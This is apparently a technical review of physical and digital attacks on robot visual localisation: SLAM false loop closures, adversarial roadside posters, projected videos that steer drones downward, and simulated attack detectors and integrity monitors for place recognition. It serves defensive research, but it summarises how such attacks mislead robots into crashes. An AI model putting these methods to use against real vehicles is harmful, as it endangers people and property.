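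Suppose the office robot is building its map and drives from the corridor at 10 metres to the similar one at 60 metres. Its wheels have measured 50 steps of 1 metre each. A false loop closure adds one more measurement, a distance of zero between the two corridors. The measurements now contradict one another, so the system looks for the map with the smallest sum of squared disagreements. If all measurements count equally and each step gets the length d, this sum is

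50(1 − d)² + (50d)²,

which is smallest when d = 1/51. Each metre of the route shrinks to 2 centimetres, and the 50 metres between the corridors become 98 centimetres. Real maps also include directions and thousands of points, but a false closure distorts them in the same way, by spreading one wrong measurement over many correct ones.

This spreading works well when the match is right. If the robot has returned to its starting point and its wheel measurements are off by 1 metre in total, the correction changes each of the 50 steps by only 2 centimetres.

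Newer optimisation methods that tolerate some false loop closures might well reject a single one. But a poster stays in place and can cause the same false match in several successive keyframes. The resulting links are consistent with one another, so they are harder to reject.

A false closure does lasting damage because the robot keeps using the distorted map. The robot adds what it sees in the second corridor to its map of the first, then compares later images with these misplaced points. In a preliminary test on recorded street images, Xu, Deng and colleagues caused a false closure at an intersection. The system moved the vehicle's estimated position to the other place and added many wrong points to the map. In teach-and-repeat navigation, by contrast, a false match does not change the database, so the next query can still match correctly.

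Preventing a true loop closure is harder for the attacker than causing a false one, which has to succeed only once, because every new keyframe gives the robot another chance to recognise the place.

### Checks on motion and geometry

SLAM systems test matches in several ways before using them. During tracking, ORB-SLAM3 and similar systems predict where each mapped point should appear by extrapolating the camera's motion between the previous two frames. They search within 15 pixels of that spot for features of a similar scale and pick the one with the most similar code. They then sort the matched pairs into twelve groups by how far each feature has rotated, and keep only the three largest groups. Finally, while calculating the camera's position, they drop pairs that are strongly inconsistent with the majority.

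Loop closing also compares the scale, position and angle of matched features. However, it cannot reject a match just because it contradicts the predicted position, since the purpose of loop closing is to correct errors accumulated in that prediction.

ORB-SLAM does not accept loop closures easily. *Why ORB-SLAM is missing commonly occurring loop closures?* (Khaliq, Anjum and colleagues, 2023) found that it often misses a large fraction of the true ones on two public datasets. However, *Perceptual Aliasing++* (Ikram, Khaliq and colleagues, 2022) placed simple, highly textured patches at different indoor locations, and according to Xu, Deng and colleagues, these patches passed all of ORB-SLAM's geometric checks and caused false loop closures.

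The likely reason is that geometric checks test whether the matched features could belong to the same rigid object or scene. Two copies of a poster have the same corners in the same arrangement, so they pass this test. The checks are good at rejecting accidental matches between scattered features, but they do not establish that the walls around the poster are the same.

Robots could share a database of attacked images to learn to recognise patches already used against other robots. This defence would work best against an attacker who reuses a design. If almost any rich texture can cause a false loop closure, a new poster may resemble nothing in the database. A broader rule against rich textures would also flag ordinary advertisements.

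### False closures on a road and in a corridor

An attacker can link two places that do not look alike at first. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on robots' sensors, describes a false loop closure in ORB-SLAM2 between a T-junction and a straight road, both from KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car. The researchers copied objects from the road into the view of the junction and added patches to both places. ORB-SLAM2 found 34 matching pairs of features, in three groups by rotation, and moved the car's estimated position from the junction to the road. This single example on a dataset, reported without a success rate, shows only that such a closure is possible.

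Xu, Deng and colleagues later caused a false loop closure on a real robot running ORB-SLAM3. They chose two similar parts of an outdoor corridor, where large white walls had few features, and placed a whiteboard with the same mosaic pattern in each. When the robot reached the second part, it closed a loop with the first and continued its map from there.

The researchers also produced the opposite error. A robot drove around a laboratory with large white walls and returned to its starting point. Before its second pass, they placed a traffic cone and a patterned whiteboard in front of the walls. The new features changed the scene so much that the robot failed to recognise it.

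Their method, SLAMTricker, first searches a recording of the route for places where the attack would need few changes. They tested it on ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM, a version of ORB-SLAM2 that ignores moving objects, repeating each attack 20 times on each of four public datasets. False closures were difficult to cause on the two indoor datasets, EuRoC and TUM, because these had few pairs of separate but similar places. Offices and city streets have more such pairs because furniture and building layouts repeat.

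In the robot tests, lower image resolution and higher speed both reduced the number of mapped points. The researchers simulated the higher speeds by dropping frames from a recording, so the robot could not react to the attack. They report that false closures became less frequent as the number of mapped points rose. However, they explain that with too few points the system cannot find enough matches to close a loop, which implies the opposite trend. It is therefore unclear whether a better camera would make false closures more or less frequent.

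The attack also depends on knowing the route. Xu, Deng and colleagues expect it to work less well if the robot strays far from the planned path. They did not test it in strong sunlight, rain or crowds.

### Posters that disrupt tracking

Much of the research on physical attacks concerns tracking instead of place recognition. Tracking compares each frame with recent ones, so it can fail without the robot confusing two places.

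In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed advertising posters with many small, nearly identical features and put them beside roads. Tracking software mismatches these features from one frame to the next and calculates a false movement. The researchers drove a car past the posters and tested five systems, including ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM.

The table gives the root mean square error for ORB-SLAM3 in different conditions. This is the square root of the average squared position error, so large errors get extra weight. It is not comparable with along-track error.

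| Condition | Error without attack | Error with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2.59 m | 9.40 m |
| Light rain | 10.82 m | 14.20 m |
| Heavy rain | 9.10 m | tracking lost |
| Bright light | 3.45 m | 14.75 m |
| Low light | 9.34 m | 15.66 m |
| Fewer than 5 moving objects | 3.26 m | 16.06 m |
| More than 10 moving objects | 13.20 m | 14.05 m |

The posters increased the error most where the system otherwise worked well. When more than ten moving objects were present, the error was already large, and the posters added less than a metre to it.

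The baseline was poor in other tests too. In a rural area, the attack raised the error from 13.92 to 25.40 metres, but the test stretches were only 20 to 80 metres long. A car with an error of almost 14 metres could not stay in its lane even without an attack. The large errors under attack are therefore weaker evidence than they seem of how the attack would affect a well-functioning navigation system.

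Posters about 50 centimetres wide did much less harm than larger ones, even when several small posters covered the same total area. Posters beside the road were more effective than posters straight ahead, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the faster movement of roadside features across the image. Posters had only a slight effect when the researchers had not adapted them to recordings of the location.

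The results were clearer on a small indoor robot. In a corridor, ORB-SLAM3's error rose from 1.52 to 7.02 metres. In a separate demonstration, the robot had to drive 8.5 metres along a corridor 2 metres wide, past a trash bin with a poster about 30 centimetres across. It drove straight to its destination when the poster was absent, but with the poster in place it mapped the corridor as curving and steered into the wall. This is good evidence that a tracking error can cause a crash, but the demonstration doesn't show how often that would happen.

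Chen and colleagues also built a detector that looks for unusually dense texture. It flagged 36 of the 38 scenarios with an attack and none of the 62 without one, though 62 is too few to rule out a false positive rate of a few per cent. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by designing posters with more natural textures.

The posters affected all five systems, including those that use lines or compare brightness in addition to matching corners. Tracking with neural networks is also vulnerable. In *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues (2022) developed patches against networks that estimate a camera's movement. They designed each patch to work on a set of images, so the attacker would not need to know exactly what the camera would see.

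### Projected video and false movement

A projected video can imitate movement directly. If most of what the camera sees moves downwards, tracking may conclude that the camera is rising.

In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) projected moving black-and-white patterns onto a screen in front of a stationary camera. They ran ORB-SLAM3 on each 30-second recording and measured how far its position estimate moved, which should have been zero. The table gives the results for one pattern, in a simulator and with a real camera at noon.

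| Distance to screen | Share of view covered in simulator | Shift in simulator | Shift with real camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | whole view | 124.7 m | 231.1 m |
| 1.0 m | 66% | 96.8 m | 199.8 m |
| 1.1 m | 54% | 81.0 m | 176.9 m |
| 1.2 m | 46% | 12.7 m, then lost | 162.2 m |
| 1.3 m | 39% | 18.3 m, then lost | 152.3 m |

In the simulator, the attack became much weaker once the screen covered less than about half the view. This is plausible because tracking discards features that disagree with the majority. The limit is approximate, since another pattern still caused a shift of 92.6 metres at 46% coverage. The results from the real camera show no sudden drop, probably because it captured a larger part of the screen than the simulated camera did.

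The largest shift, with a third pattern at night, was 252 metres, but this figure is probably in an arbitrary scale. A single camera cannot measure absolute distance, because a small movement near the camera looks like a large one further away. Taken literally, the shift corresponds to a speed of 8.4 metres per second. A screen that fills the view from 80 centimetres away is only about a metre wide, so the pattern would have had to cross it about eight times per second, too fast for a search within 15 pixels. The stationary camera still appeared to travel a long way, whatever the scale.

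Ebine and colleagues tested the effect on a drone only in simulation. The drone flew through a warehouse towards a screen 12 metres wide and 9 metres high, 60 metres from its starting point. The video on the screen made ORB-SLAM3 overestimate the drone's height, so the controller steered it downwards. Smaller screens caused smaller deviations.

The paper gives the drop as about 70 metres in one passage and about 60 metres in another. The drone started on the ground and was meant to fly only 3 metres up, so the simulated floor evidently did not stop its fall. A real drone would have crashed after falling 3 metres. The experiment shows that the false estimate can steer a drone towards the ground, but the size of the drop has no practical meaning.

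Xu, Deng and colleagues achieved a similar effect on their ground robot. They projected a picture of a large tree onto a wall, waited until the system had added the picture's features to its map, and then moved the picture to the right. The estimated position shifted sideways, and the robot hit a wall while trying to return to its path. In another test, a second robot carrying white paper drove in front of the first and hid most of the mapped points. The first robot lost track of its position and took about 12 seconds to recover it.

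A slow shift can get past the motion check because the prediction for each frame builds on the movement estimated for the last one. Once a little false movement passes the check, the system predicts more of the same. Long stops give an attacker more time. A car waiting 60 to 90 seconds at a red light records 600 to 900 frames at ten per second, and few of them become keyframes that could trigger a correction.

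Both teams recommend combining the camera with other sensors. In Ebine and colleagues' stationary test, for example, an inertial sensor would have registered no movement. They also suggest adding lidar, although its weight shortens a drone's flight time, or removing moving objects from the image, which would not help against a stationary poster. Xu, Deng and colleagues also propose choosing matched features partly at random so that an attacker cannot predict which ones will be used, but they concede that this would make tracking less reliable.

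### No physical tests on current VPR models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a physical attack on the learned descriptors of current VPR models. In their November 2026 review of attacks on such models, Kira and colleagues name only digital ones. The block attacks by Malone and colleagues were also digital.

In the closest work, *Adversarial Attack Against Image-Based Localization Neural Networks*, Brand and colleagues (2022) trained a network to locate a vehicle from rendered images of a simulated city. They then designed a pattern that, when placed in the scene, made the network misjudge the vehicle's position, so the vehicle missed a turn at an intersection. However, the network had learned that particular city, whereas a VPR model has to recognise places in any database.

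Other parts of SLAM that use learning or more complex descriptions are also vulnerable, at least to digital attacks. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) disrupted a SLAM system on the TUM dataset by attacking the neural network that finds its features, without using the network's internals. Some loop detectors represent a scene as a graph of features and objects, and researchers have fooled one by making small changes to its graph. Such changes are harder to notice than a poster, but making them requires access to the robot's data.

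The results on ORB-SLAM do not transfer directly to VPR models. In ORB-SLAM2, a few dozen matched corners can be enough to cause a false loop closure, even if the rest of the image is different. A VPR descriptor represents the whole image, so it depends on a poster's surroundings as well as the poster. If every part of the image contributed equally, an object that had moved from one place to another since the teaching drive would have to fill about half the view for the robot to confuse the two places, the same threshold as for numbers copied from an earlier query.

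Real networks do not weight all parts of an image equally. SALAD can put uninformative features in its dustbin, which might remove a poster's influence or, if the poster looks distinctive, increase it. An attacker with the model's gradients could design a poster with far more influence than expected for its area. The white-box attacks at 1/255 show how sensitive these networks are, but they changed pixels across the whole image and did not have to work after printing or with a moving camera.

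A geometric check of the best candidates would probably defeat a poster that only disturbs the descriptor, because the wrong place would share few features with the query. It would be less reliable against copies of the same object in two different places. The descriptor of the whole scene could be a better safeguard against this attack, provided the object does not dominate it.

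## How good a detector must be to help a robot

An attack detector labels a query image as attacked or not. Even a mediocre one could be useful, because a robot that takes ten images per second can ignore some of them and still keep track of its position. In a study presented at the IROS robotics conference in October 2025, Malone and colleagues tested how many mistakes a detector can make before it stops helping. As Kira and colleagues point out, the study proposed detection as a safeguard but trained no defence. It simulated a detector with random draws at fixed error rates, so the results show how much a detector of a given quality would help, but not whether anyone can build it.

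### Hidden zones and two speeds

The simulated robot crosses hostile territory and can drive fast or slow. The route consists of evenly distributed zones, each with one safe speed. The attacker alters each image with a probability of 10% at the safe speed and 70% at the other speed. The robot isn't given the safe speeds or the zone boundaries.

Malone and colleagues assigned the safe speeds at random, with roughly as many fast zones as slow ones. They repeated the experiment with 100 different layouts on each of the Office and Campus routes, using the same layouts for every method. For each attack, they picked one of their eight descriptor attacks at random and overwrote between 10% and 50% of the descriptor.

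The simulated detector flags each attacked image with one fixed probability, the true positive rate, and each unaltered image with another, the false positive rate. The team tested true positive rates of 50%, 60%, 75%, 85% and 95%. The false positive rate was always 100% minus the true positive rate, so a "75/25" detector catches three quarters of the attacks and flags a quarter of the unaltered images.

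The robot can reject position estimates while it detects attacks. It also counts the detector's flags, and after ten of them it tries two speeds for ten images each, then continues at the speed that produced fewer flags. With images 5 centimetres apart, the trial covers about a metre.

Two robots without a detector serve as comparisons. One always drives at the fast speed, and the other picks a random speed at the start of each zone. A real robot couldn't do the latter because it wouldn't know where the zones begin. Malone and colleagues included it only to check whether changing speed helps by itself.

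The images come from recordings, so no robot changed speed. Speed is a label that sets the chance of an attack. Malone and colleagues defend this choice by saying speed stands for any operating state a vehicle can change, such as its sensors or its route. They have in mind convoys and drones that must change how they operate to reduce their exposure to a threat without knowing what triggers it.

### Why counting flags works

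A robot moving at a fixed speed spends about half the route in zones where that speed is safe and half in zones where it is not. The attacker therefore alters about 40% of the robot's images, the average of the 10% and 70% rates in the two kinds of zone.

If the attacker alters a share a of the images, a detector with true positive rate T and false positive rate F flags a share of

F + a(T − F).

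The 75/25 detector flags 30% of images at the safe speed and 60% at the unsafe one. The difference between the two rates is always 0.6(T − F), because the attack probabilities at the two speeds differ by 60 percentage points. A 50/50 detector flags half of the images at either speed, so its flags carry no information.

With only ten images per speed, chance can reverse the result. The table gives the probability that the robot picks the safe speed after a trial, calculated from the binomial distribution. The calculation assumes that the trial stays within one zone and that the robot breaks ties at random.

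| Detector (true/false positives) | Flags at safe speed | Flags at unsafe speed | Trial picks safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60/40 | 42% | 54% | 70% |
| 75/25 | 30% | 60% | 91% |
| 85/15 | 22% | 64% | 98% |
| 95/5 | 14% | 68% | over 99% |

A detector that misclassifies one image in four leads to the right decision nine times in ten, because each decision is based on twenty images.

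### The mean error falls by about half

The table gives the mean along-track errors that Malone and colleagues measured, in metres.

| Route | Model | No detector | 50/50 | 60/40 | 75/25 | 85/15 | 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | AP-GeM | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Office | NetVLAD | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Office | SALAD | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
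| Campus | AP-GeM | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Campus | NetVLAD | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.01 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Campus | SALAD | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The 75/25 detector reduced the mean error by 42% (SALAD on Campus) to 60% (NetVLAD on Campus), which Malone and colleagues summarise as about 50%. Using the 50/50 detector or choosing a random speed for each zone made almost no difference.

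No detector lowered the median error by more than 2 centimetres. The maximum error stayed the same in all six rows up to 85/15, and at 95/5 it fell in only three rows, by 1 to 3 metres. None of these detectors is good enough for a robot that must never make a large error.

A 60/40 detector already removes between 20% and 30% of the mean error, and returns diminish from the start. Per percentage point, the error fell fastest between 50% and 60% in all six rows, although for SALAD on the Office route the step from 60% to 75% was almost as good. Malone and colleagues describe a jump in performance at 75%, with diminishing returns only after that, but the step from 60% to 75% is 1.5 times as large as the others, so a larger improvement would be expected there.

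### Rejected estimates do not count

A detector can lower the mean error by keeping the robot at the safe speed or by making it reject bad estimates. Malone and colleagues do not say whether the mean error includes rejected estimates, but we can infer from their results that it does not. If it did, only the choice of speed could lower it, at best by reducing the share of attacked images from 40% to 10%. The mean error could then fall to no less than a quarter of its original value. For NetVLAD on Campus, a quarter of the original 1.44 metres is 0.36 metres, but the mean error with the 95/5 detector is 0.35 metres. The true limit would be well above 0.36 metres, because unaltered images also have some error and the robot has to keep trying the unsafe speed.

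A rough calculation, not from Malone and colleagues, separates the two effects. Suppose the zones are long, the count of flags restarts after each trial, and the robot discards every flagged image. With the 75/25 detector, the robot needs about 33 images at the safe speed to collect ten flags, or 17 at the unsafe speed, and each trial takes another 20 images. These counts and the success rate of the trials determine the share of the journey spent at each speed, which is used to calculate the other columns.

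| Detector | Images at unsafe speed | Images attacked | Images discarded | Attacked share of the images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 50/50 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 60/40 | 37% | 32% | 46% | 24% |
| 75/25 | 22% | 23% | 37% | 9% |
| 85/15 | 16% | 20% | 29% | 4% |
| 95/5 | 11% | 17% | 20% | 1% |

If the mean error is a base level for unaltered images plus an amount proportional to the last column, the errors measured with no detector and with the 95/5 detector are enough to predict the errors with the 60/40, 75/25 and 85/15 detectors. All 18 predictions are within 3 centimetres of the measured means. For SALAD on the Office route, the predicted errors are 0.42, 0.25 and 0.19 metres, and the measured errors are 0.44, 0.25 and 0.20 metres.

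Neither effect alone fits as well. If a robot discarded flagged images but never changed speed, 18% of the images it kept would be attacked. The same method predicts an error of 0.34 metres for SALAD at 75/25 in that case, which is too high. If the robot only changed speed, unaltered images would need to have a negative error to match the figures for SALAD on the Office route. The error therefore probably halves because of both effects, and a robot that cannot change how it operates would still get a good part of the benefit by ignoring flagged images.

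The calculation also gives an estimate of the error without any attack. For NetVLAD on the Office route, this is about 0.47 metres, a third of the error under attack. That would help explain why NetVLAD seemed to have more bad matches there than the attacks could account for.

The mean leaves out rejected estimates, so it does not reflect the effect of losing them. By this calculation, the robot with the 75/25 detector discards more than a third of its images, and slightly over half of those are unaltered. This hardly matters on these routes because the next image is only 5 centimetres away, but it matters more if the robot rejects many images in a row.

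A robot that rejects too many good estimates overshoots its goal. Claxton and colleagues measured this effect in an experiment with no attacker. With SALAD and no filter, the robot stopped within half a metre of the goal in 59% of trips. With a strict limit on the match distance, it did so in only 32%, and its mean stopping distance from the goal rose from 3.58 to 13.17 metres.

### Time under attack

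Malone and colleagues also recorded the share of images attacked, the share taken at the unsafe speed and the longest unbroken run of attacked images. All three fell as the detector improved.

The longest run became shorter, which the paper found interesting because the simulation decides independently for each image whether to attack it. This is probably because long runs need long stretches at the unsafe speed. On the Office route, a robot at a fixed speed takes about 700 of its 1,400 images at the unsafe speed. With a 70% chance of attack for each, the longest run is typically about 15 images, or three quarters of a metre. A robot with a good detector visits the unsafe speed mainly during trials, for ten images at a time, so a run of 15 is unlikely.

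The 50/50 detector did not reduce the localisation error, but it did make the time under attack vary less from one layout to the next. At a fixed speed, a robot's time under attack depends heavily on the layout, because most of the zones may happen to be unsafe at that speed. A robot whose detector flags half of all images starts a trial about every 20 images and then picks a speed more or less at random, so it drives about half of every zone at each speed, whatever the layout. Malone and colleagues call the more even exposure potentially desirable but do not think it justifies the constant speed changes.

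### When the vehicle counts as lost

Repeated attacks can do more harm than the mean error indicates, because small errors may add up until the robot gets lost, or delays may ruin a mission with a deadline. To represent this, Malone and colleagues count the robot as lost once the attacker has altered more than a set share of the images on a run. They propose 50% and also test other thresholds.

| Threshold | Runs completed without a detector | Runs completed with a detector |
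|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75–95% | 100% with every detector |
| 33% | 10–20% | typically 100% with detectors better than 60/40 |

At 50%, the robot completed every run even with the 50/50 detector, whose output is unrelated to attacks, so this result does not show that detection helped. The robot succeeded because it changed speed often, which keeps the share of attacked images close to 40% in every layout, safely below the threshold. A robot that alternated between the speeds every metre would have done equally well without a detector.

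The random layout of the zones explains the losses at a fixed speed. The share of attacked images exceeds 50% only if the chosen speed is unsafe in more than two thirds of the zones. Malone and colleagues do not state the number of zones, but if there were ten of equal size, each decided by a fair coin toss, a robot without a detector would complete 83% of the runs at the 50% threshold and roughly 17% at the 33% threshold. Both figures fall within the measured ranges.

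The 33% threshold is a better test, because a robot that changes speed at random exceeds it. By the calculation above, the 60/40 detector lowers the attacked share to 32% on average, just below the threshold, and the 75/25 detector lowers it to 23%. This would also explain why, with each detector, the robot went from completing no runs to completing all of them within a narrow range of thresholds. With SALAD on the Campus route, Malone and colleagues found thresholds at which the robot completed every run with the 75/25 detector and none without a detector.

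However, the threshold counts every attack, whether or not it has an effect. The flat and random attacks rarely change the match, and an attacked image cannot mislead the robot if the robot rejects it. A robot could therefore count as lost even if its position estimate was correct throughout.

### False alarms without an attacker

Most robots will not be under attack for most of their time, but a detector with a 25% false positive rate would still flag one image in four. If flags simply accumulate, the robot would reach ten flags after about 40 images, or 2 metres, and start a trial. Each trial takes 20 images, so the robot would spend a third of its journey testing speeds needlessly. It would run about 23 trials on the Office route and 53 on Campus. A 5% false positive rate would reduce the number on the Office route to about six.

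Counting only recent flags would help. Suppose a trial requires at least ten flags among the last 20 images. With the 75/25 detector, a robot that is not under attack would meet this condition in 1.4% of 20-image windows, and a robot at the unsafe speed would meet it in 87%. Malone and colleagues do not describe such a window.

Research on other sensors suggests how much harm false alarms can do. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) covers drones and ground robots whose satellite receiver or motion sensor readings an attacker has falsified. Its defence, DeLorean, identifies suspect sensors and then steers the vehicle without them. A false alarm makes the vehicle perform unnecessary manoeuvres. In a simulated wind of 15 kilometres per hour with no attacker, three comparison methods raised false alarms in 15 to 20% of cases, and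 the resulting manoeuvres delayed missions by more than 10% on average. DeLorean raised false alarms in 5% of cases and delayed missions by about 1%.

Only 20 of these missions were flown with each method, so 5% probably means a single false alarm. The rates also seem to be percentages of missions, whereas those in the VPR experiment are percentages of images. A detector that wrongly flagged 25% of images would raise false alarms on every trip.

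False positive rates also depend on test conditions. *PID-Piper* reported no false positives for its detector and recovery system, but the later drone study measured a rate of 15% for the same detector in wind. Rain, glare or crowds could similarly cause false positives in a detector for camera images.

The detector could also be less accurate at one speed than at the other. If motion blur at the fast speed caused extra false alarms, the robot would tend to choose the slow speed whether or not it was safe. This problem would not appear with the recorded images, which are equally sharp at both simulated speeds.

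### What the fixed pairs of rates leave out

Requiring the true and false positive rates to add up to 100% makes the detectors easy to compare but leaves out the most useful ones. A detector normally produces a score and flags an attack when the score passes a threshold that its designer chooses. A higher threshold catches fewer attacks but causes fewer false alarms, and the two rates rarely add up to exactly 100%.

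A detector affects the gap between the flag rates at the two speeds only through the difference between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. A detector that catches half of the attacks and never raises a false alarm therefore produces the same gap as the 75/25 detector, which catches 75% of attacks and flags 25% of clean images. Its flags are also less noisy, so the robot picks the safe speed in 96% of trials instead of 91%. In the calculation for long zones, about 7% of the images it lets through are attacked, compared with 9% for the 75/25 detector, and it discards only 7% of all images instead of 37%. Its main drawback is that it collects flags more slowly, so the robot takes longer to react when it enters a new zone.

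False positives therefore explain the poor result for the detector with a 50% true positive rate. The designer of a robot that is seldom attacked would do better to aim for few false alarms than for a true positive rate of 75%.

### Misses that come in groups

The simulated detector classifies each image independently, so at a 75% true positive rate the chance that it misses ten attacked images in a row is about one in a million. A real detector that misses one attacked image will probably also miss the next, because the next image shows almost the same scene with almost the same alteration.

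A detector that always recognises six of the eight attack types and never the other two has a true positive rate of 75% in this experiment, where the type changes at random with every image. An attacker who used only one of the two unrecognised types would reduce that rate to zero. If the false positive rate is 25%, the detector then flags 22.5% of the images at the safe speed and only 7.5% at the unsafe one, because fewer images at the unsafe speed are unaltered and able to cause false alarms. The trial then leads the robot to choose the unsafe speed 82% of the time. Counting flags favours the unsafe speed whenever the true positive rate is below the false positive rate.

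Errors can also depend on when an attack begins and ends. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) describes a detector that compares a robot's sensor readings and commands with its expected motion. According to the paper, errors are inevitable when an attack starts or stops. In the simulation by Malone and colleagues, this happens at 42% of images at the unsafe speed. A detector of this type might do badly there but well against an attack that lasts several seconds, so independent draws do not always make the task easier than it would be in practice.

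### An attacker who does not keep to the odds

Changing speed helps only if the attacker's behaviour stays the same within a zone. If the attacker altered 40% of the images at both speeds, the trials would be pointless. The robot could still discard flagged images, and with the 75/25 detector, 18% of the remaining images would be attacked. If the attacker altered 70% at both speeds, that share would be 44%. If the attacker altered every image, all the images the robot kept would be attacked. Discarding flagged images therefore improves the position estimate only when the attacker leaves enough images unaltered.

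An attacker who knew the rule could also exploit the trials by altering the ten images at one speed, leaving those at the other speed alone, and resuming the attack once the robot had settled on the second speed. The robot would then need another ten flags before it tried again.

The 60-point difference between the attack probabilities matters as much as the quality of the detector. If the probabilities were 30% and 50%, the attacker would still alter 40% of the images on average, but the 75/25 detector would flag 40% at one speed and 50% at the other. A ten-image trial would pick the safer speed only about two thirds of the time. To be right nine times in ten, the robot would need roughly 100 images per speed, or 10 metres of driving for each trial, which is longer than a zone if the Office route has ten zones. Even a correct choice would help much less, because the attacker would still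 alter 30% of the images at the safer speed.

This also limits how well speed can represent a choice of sensor or route. Switching between two cameras for ten images each is easy for a robot, and an attack on the data from one camera may not affect the other, so the difference in attack probability could be even larger than in the experiment. Trying a different route for ten images is seldom possible, because the robot would have to drive to it and might have to come back. Each trial also takes longer when there are more than two options. A vehicle with five possible states would need 50 images to test each one for ten images.

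## Monitors that predict when a match is wrong

Unlike an attack detector, an integrity monitor judges whether a match is within tolerance, whatever the cause of any error. It should accept an attacked image that still matches the right place and reject an unaltered image that does not. *Going Places* (2025), a review of place recognition in machines and animals, calls this kind of self-assessment a critical capability. Malone and colleagues suggest using research on integrity monitors to design attack detectors, but did not try it. Nobody appears to have tested an integrity monitor on attacked images, so its value under attack has to be inferred from how it works and how it handles ordinary errors.

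### A small network that checks each match

Claxton and colleagues' monitor uses four lists of numbers that any VPR system already has: the distances from the query to all the stored images, the query's descriptor, the descriptor of the best match, and the difference between those two descriptors. It summarises each list with 48 statistics, so its network receives 192 numbers whatever the length of the route. The network has four layers of 128 neurons and produces an output between 0 and 1. A high output means the match is probably within 0.5 metres indoors or 1 metre outdoors.

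For training, each match has a label P, which is 1 if the match was within tolerance and 0 if it was not. With P̂ as the network's output, the loss is the average of

(P − P̂)² if P = 1, and α(P − P̂)² if P = 0.

The weight α makes the loss larger for accepting a bad match than for rejecting a good one. With α = 6, an output of 0.8 for a bad match gives a loss of 3.84, while an output of 0.2 for a good match gives 0.64. If the monitor accepts outputs above one half, the loss is smallest when it accepts only matches whose probability of being right exceeds α/(1 + α). Claxton and colleagues used weights of 6 for AP-GeM, 3 for NetVLAD and 35 for SALAD, which correspond to probabilities of 86%, 75% and 97%.

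An earlier monitor from the same group used a simpler classifier and needed retraining for every environment, whereas the new one needs training once per VPR model. The new monitor's training images came from a simulated office and a part of the campus away from the test route.

### Stopping at a goal

In the first experiment, the robot had to stop at a goal 5, 10, 25 or 50 metres along the route. It acted on each estimate separately and stopped at the first accepted one that placed it at or past the goal. A trip succeeded if the robot stopped within half a metre of the goal. The four distances, 50 starting points, two environments and two conditions (normal and adverse) give 800 trips per VPR model. These trips total 18 kilometres, but the team recorded only about 1.5 kilometres of driving, so most of them must be replays.

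| Model | Success without monitor | Success with monitor | Mean goal error without | Mean goal error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-GeM | 34.4% | 50.9% | 12.40 m | 3.30 m |
| NetVLAD | 31.0% | 47.1% | 13.48 m | 4.71 m |
| SALAD | 59.0% | 67.4% | 3.58 m | 1.14 m |

Across the three models, the average success rate rose from about 41% to 55%, and the mean distance between the goal and the stopping point fell from 9.8 to 3.1 metres. A better VPR model helped more than the monitor did, since SALAD without a monitor succeeded more often than the older models with one.

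The maximum error stayed at 50 metres for all three models. The goal was 50 metres away, so in the worst case the robot stopped almost where it started. A 50-metre trip takes about 1,000 images. If each accepted estimate independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly placing the robot beyond the goal, only 37% of these trips would reach the goal.

### Using the best match of the last metre and a half

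The second experiment added odometry, the distance measured at the wheels. The robot keeps its matches from the last 1.5 metres, about 30 images, and discards those that the monitor rejects. It then picks the remaining match with the smallest descriptor distance and adds the distance driven since that match to the position it gave. If the match placed the robot at 10 metres and the robot has driven 1.2 metres since, the estimate is 11.2 metres. If the monitor has rejected all the recent matches, the robot gives no estimate.

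For comparison, the robot used the same method without discarding any matches. Precision is the share of estimates within tolerance, and recall falls when the robot withholds estimates that are within tolerance.

| Model | Mean error without and with monitor | Maximum error without and with | Precision without and with | Recall with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-GeM | 2.29 m, 0.32 m | 104 m, 33 m | 97.1%, 99.9% | 89.6% |
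| NetVLAD | 3.51 m, 1.16 m | 138 m, 99 m | 94.1%, 98.3% | 91.3% |
| SALAD | 0.19 m, 0.19 m | 2.9 m, 2.2 m | 100%, 100% | 99.6% |

On average, the monitor reduced the mean along-track error from 2.0 to just over 0.5 metres and raised precision from about 97% to 99%. With SALAD, it had almost nothing to correct.

Most of the gain in precision comes from the history rather than the monitor. In a separate test on images from the same two environments, single NetVLAD matches were right 75.4% of the time. Filtering them with the monitor raised this to 87.2%, and choosing the best of the last 30 matches without a monitor raised it to 94.1%.

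A fixed limit on descriptor distance was sometimes as good as the monitor. For AP-GeM, a limit with similar recall gave a mean error of 0.25 metres, slightly lower than the monitor's 0.32. For NetVLAD, a limit did much worse, with a mean error of 2.89 metres against the monitor's 1.16. The monitor's advantage is that it worked reasonably well for all three models.

### How many wrong matches it catches

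Claxton and colleagues also applied the monitor to single NetVLAD matches from two datasets it had not been trained on. Their precision and recall figures are enough to calculate how many right and wrong matches it rejected.

| Images | Precision without monitor | Precision with monitor | Wrong matches rejected | Right matches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and Campus | 75.4% | 87.2% | about 70% | about 34% |
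| Oxford RobotCar | 77.0% | 83.1% | 40% | 12% |
| Nordland | 8.6% | 13.6% | 72% | 53% |

Even in familiar conditions, these rates are slightly worse than the 75% and 25% at which a simulated attack detector halved the mean error. On Nordland, where the robot matches summer images to winter ones, six out of seven accepted matches were still wrong. An attack would also be unfamiliar, and unlike a change of season, it can be designed to look like a good match.

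### The spread of the scores

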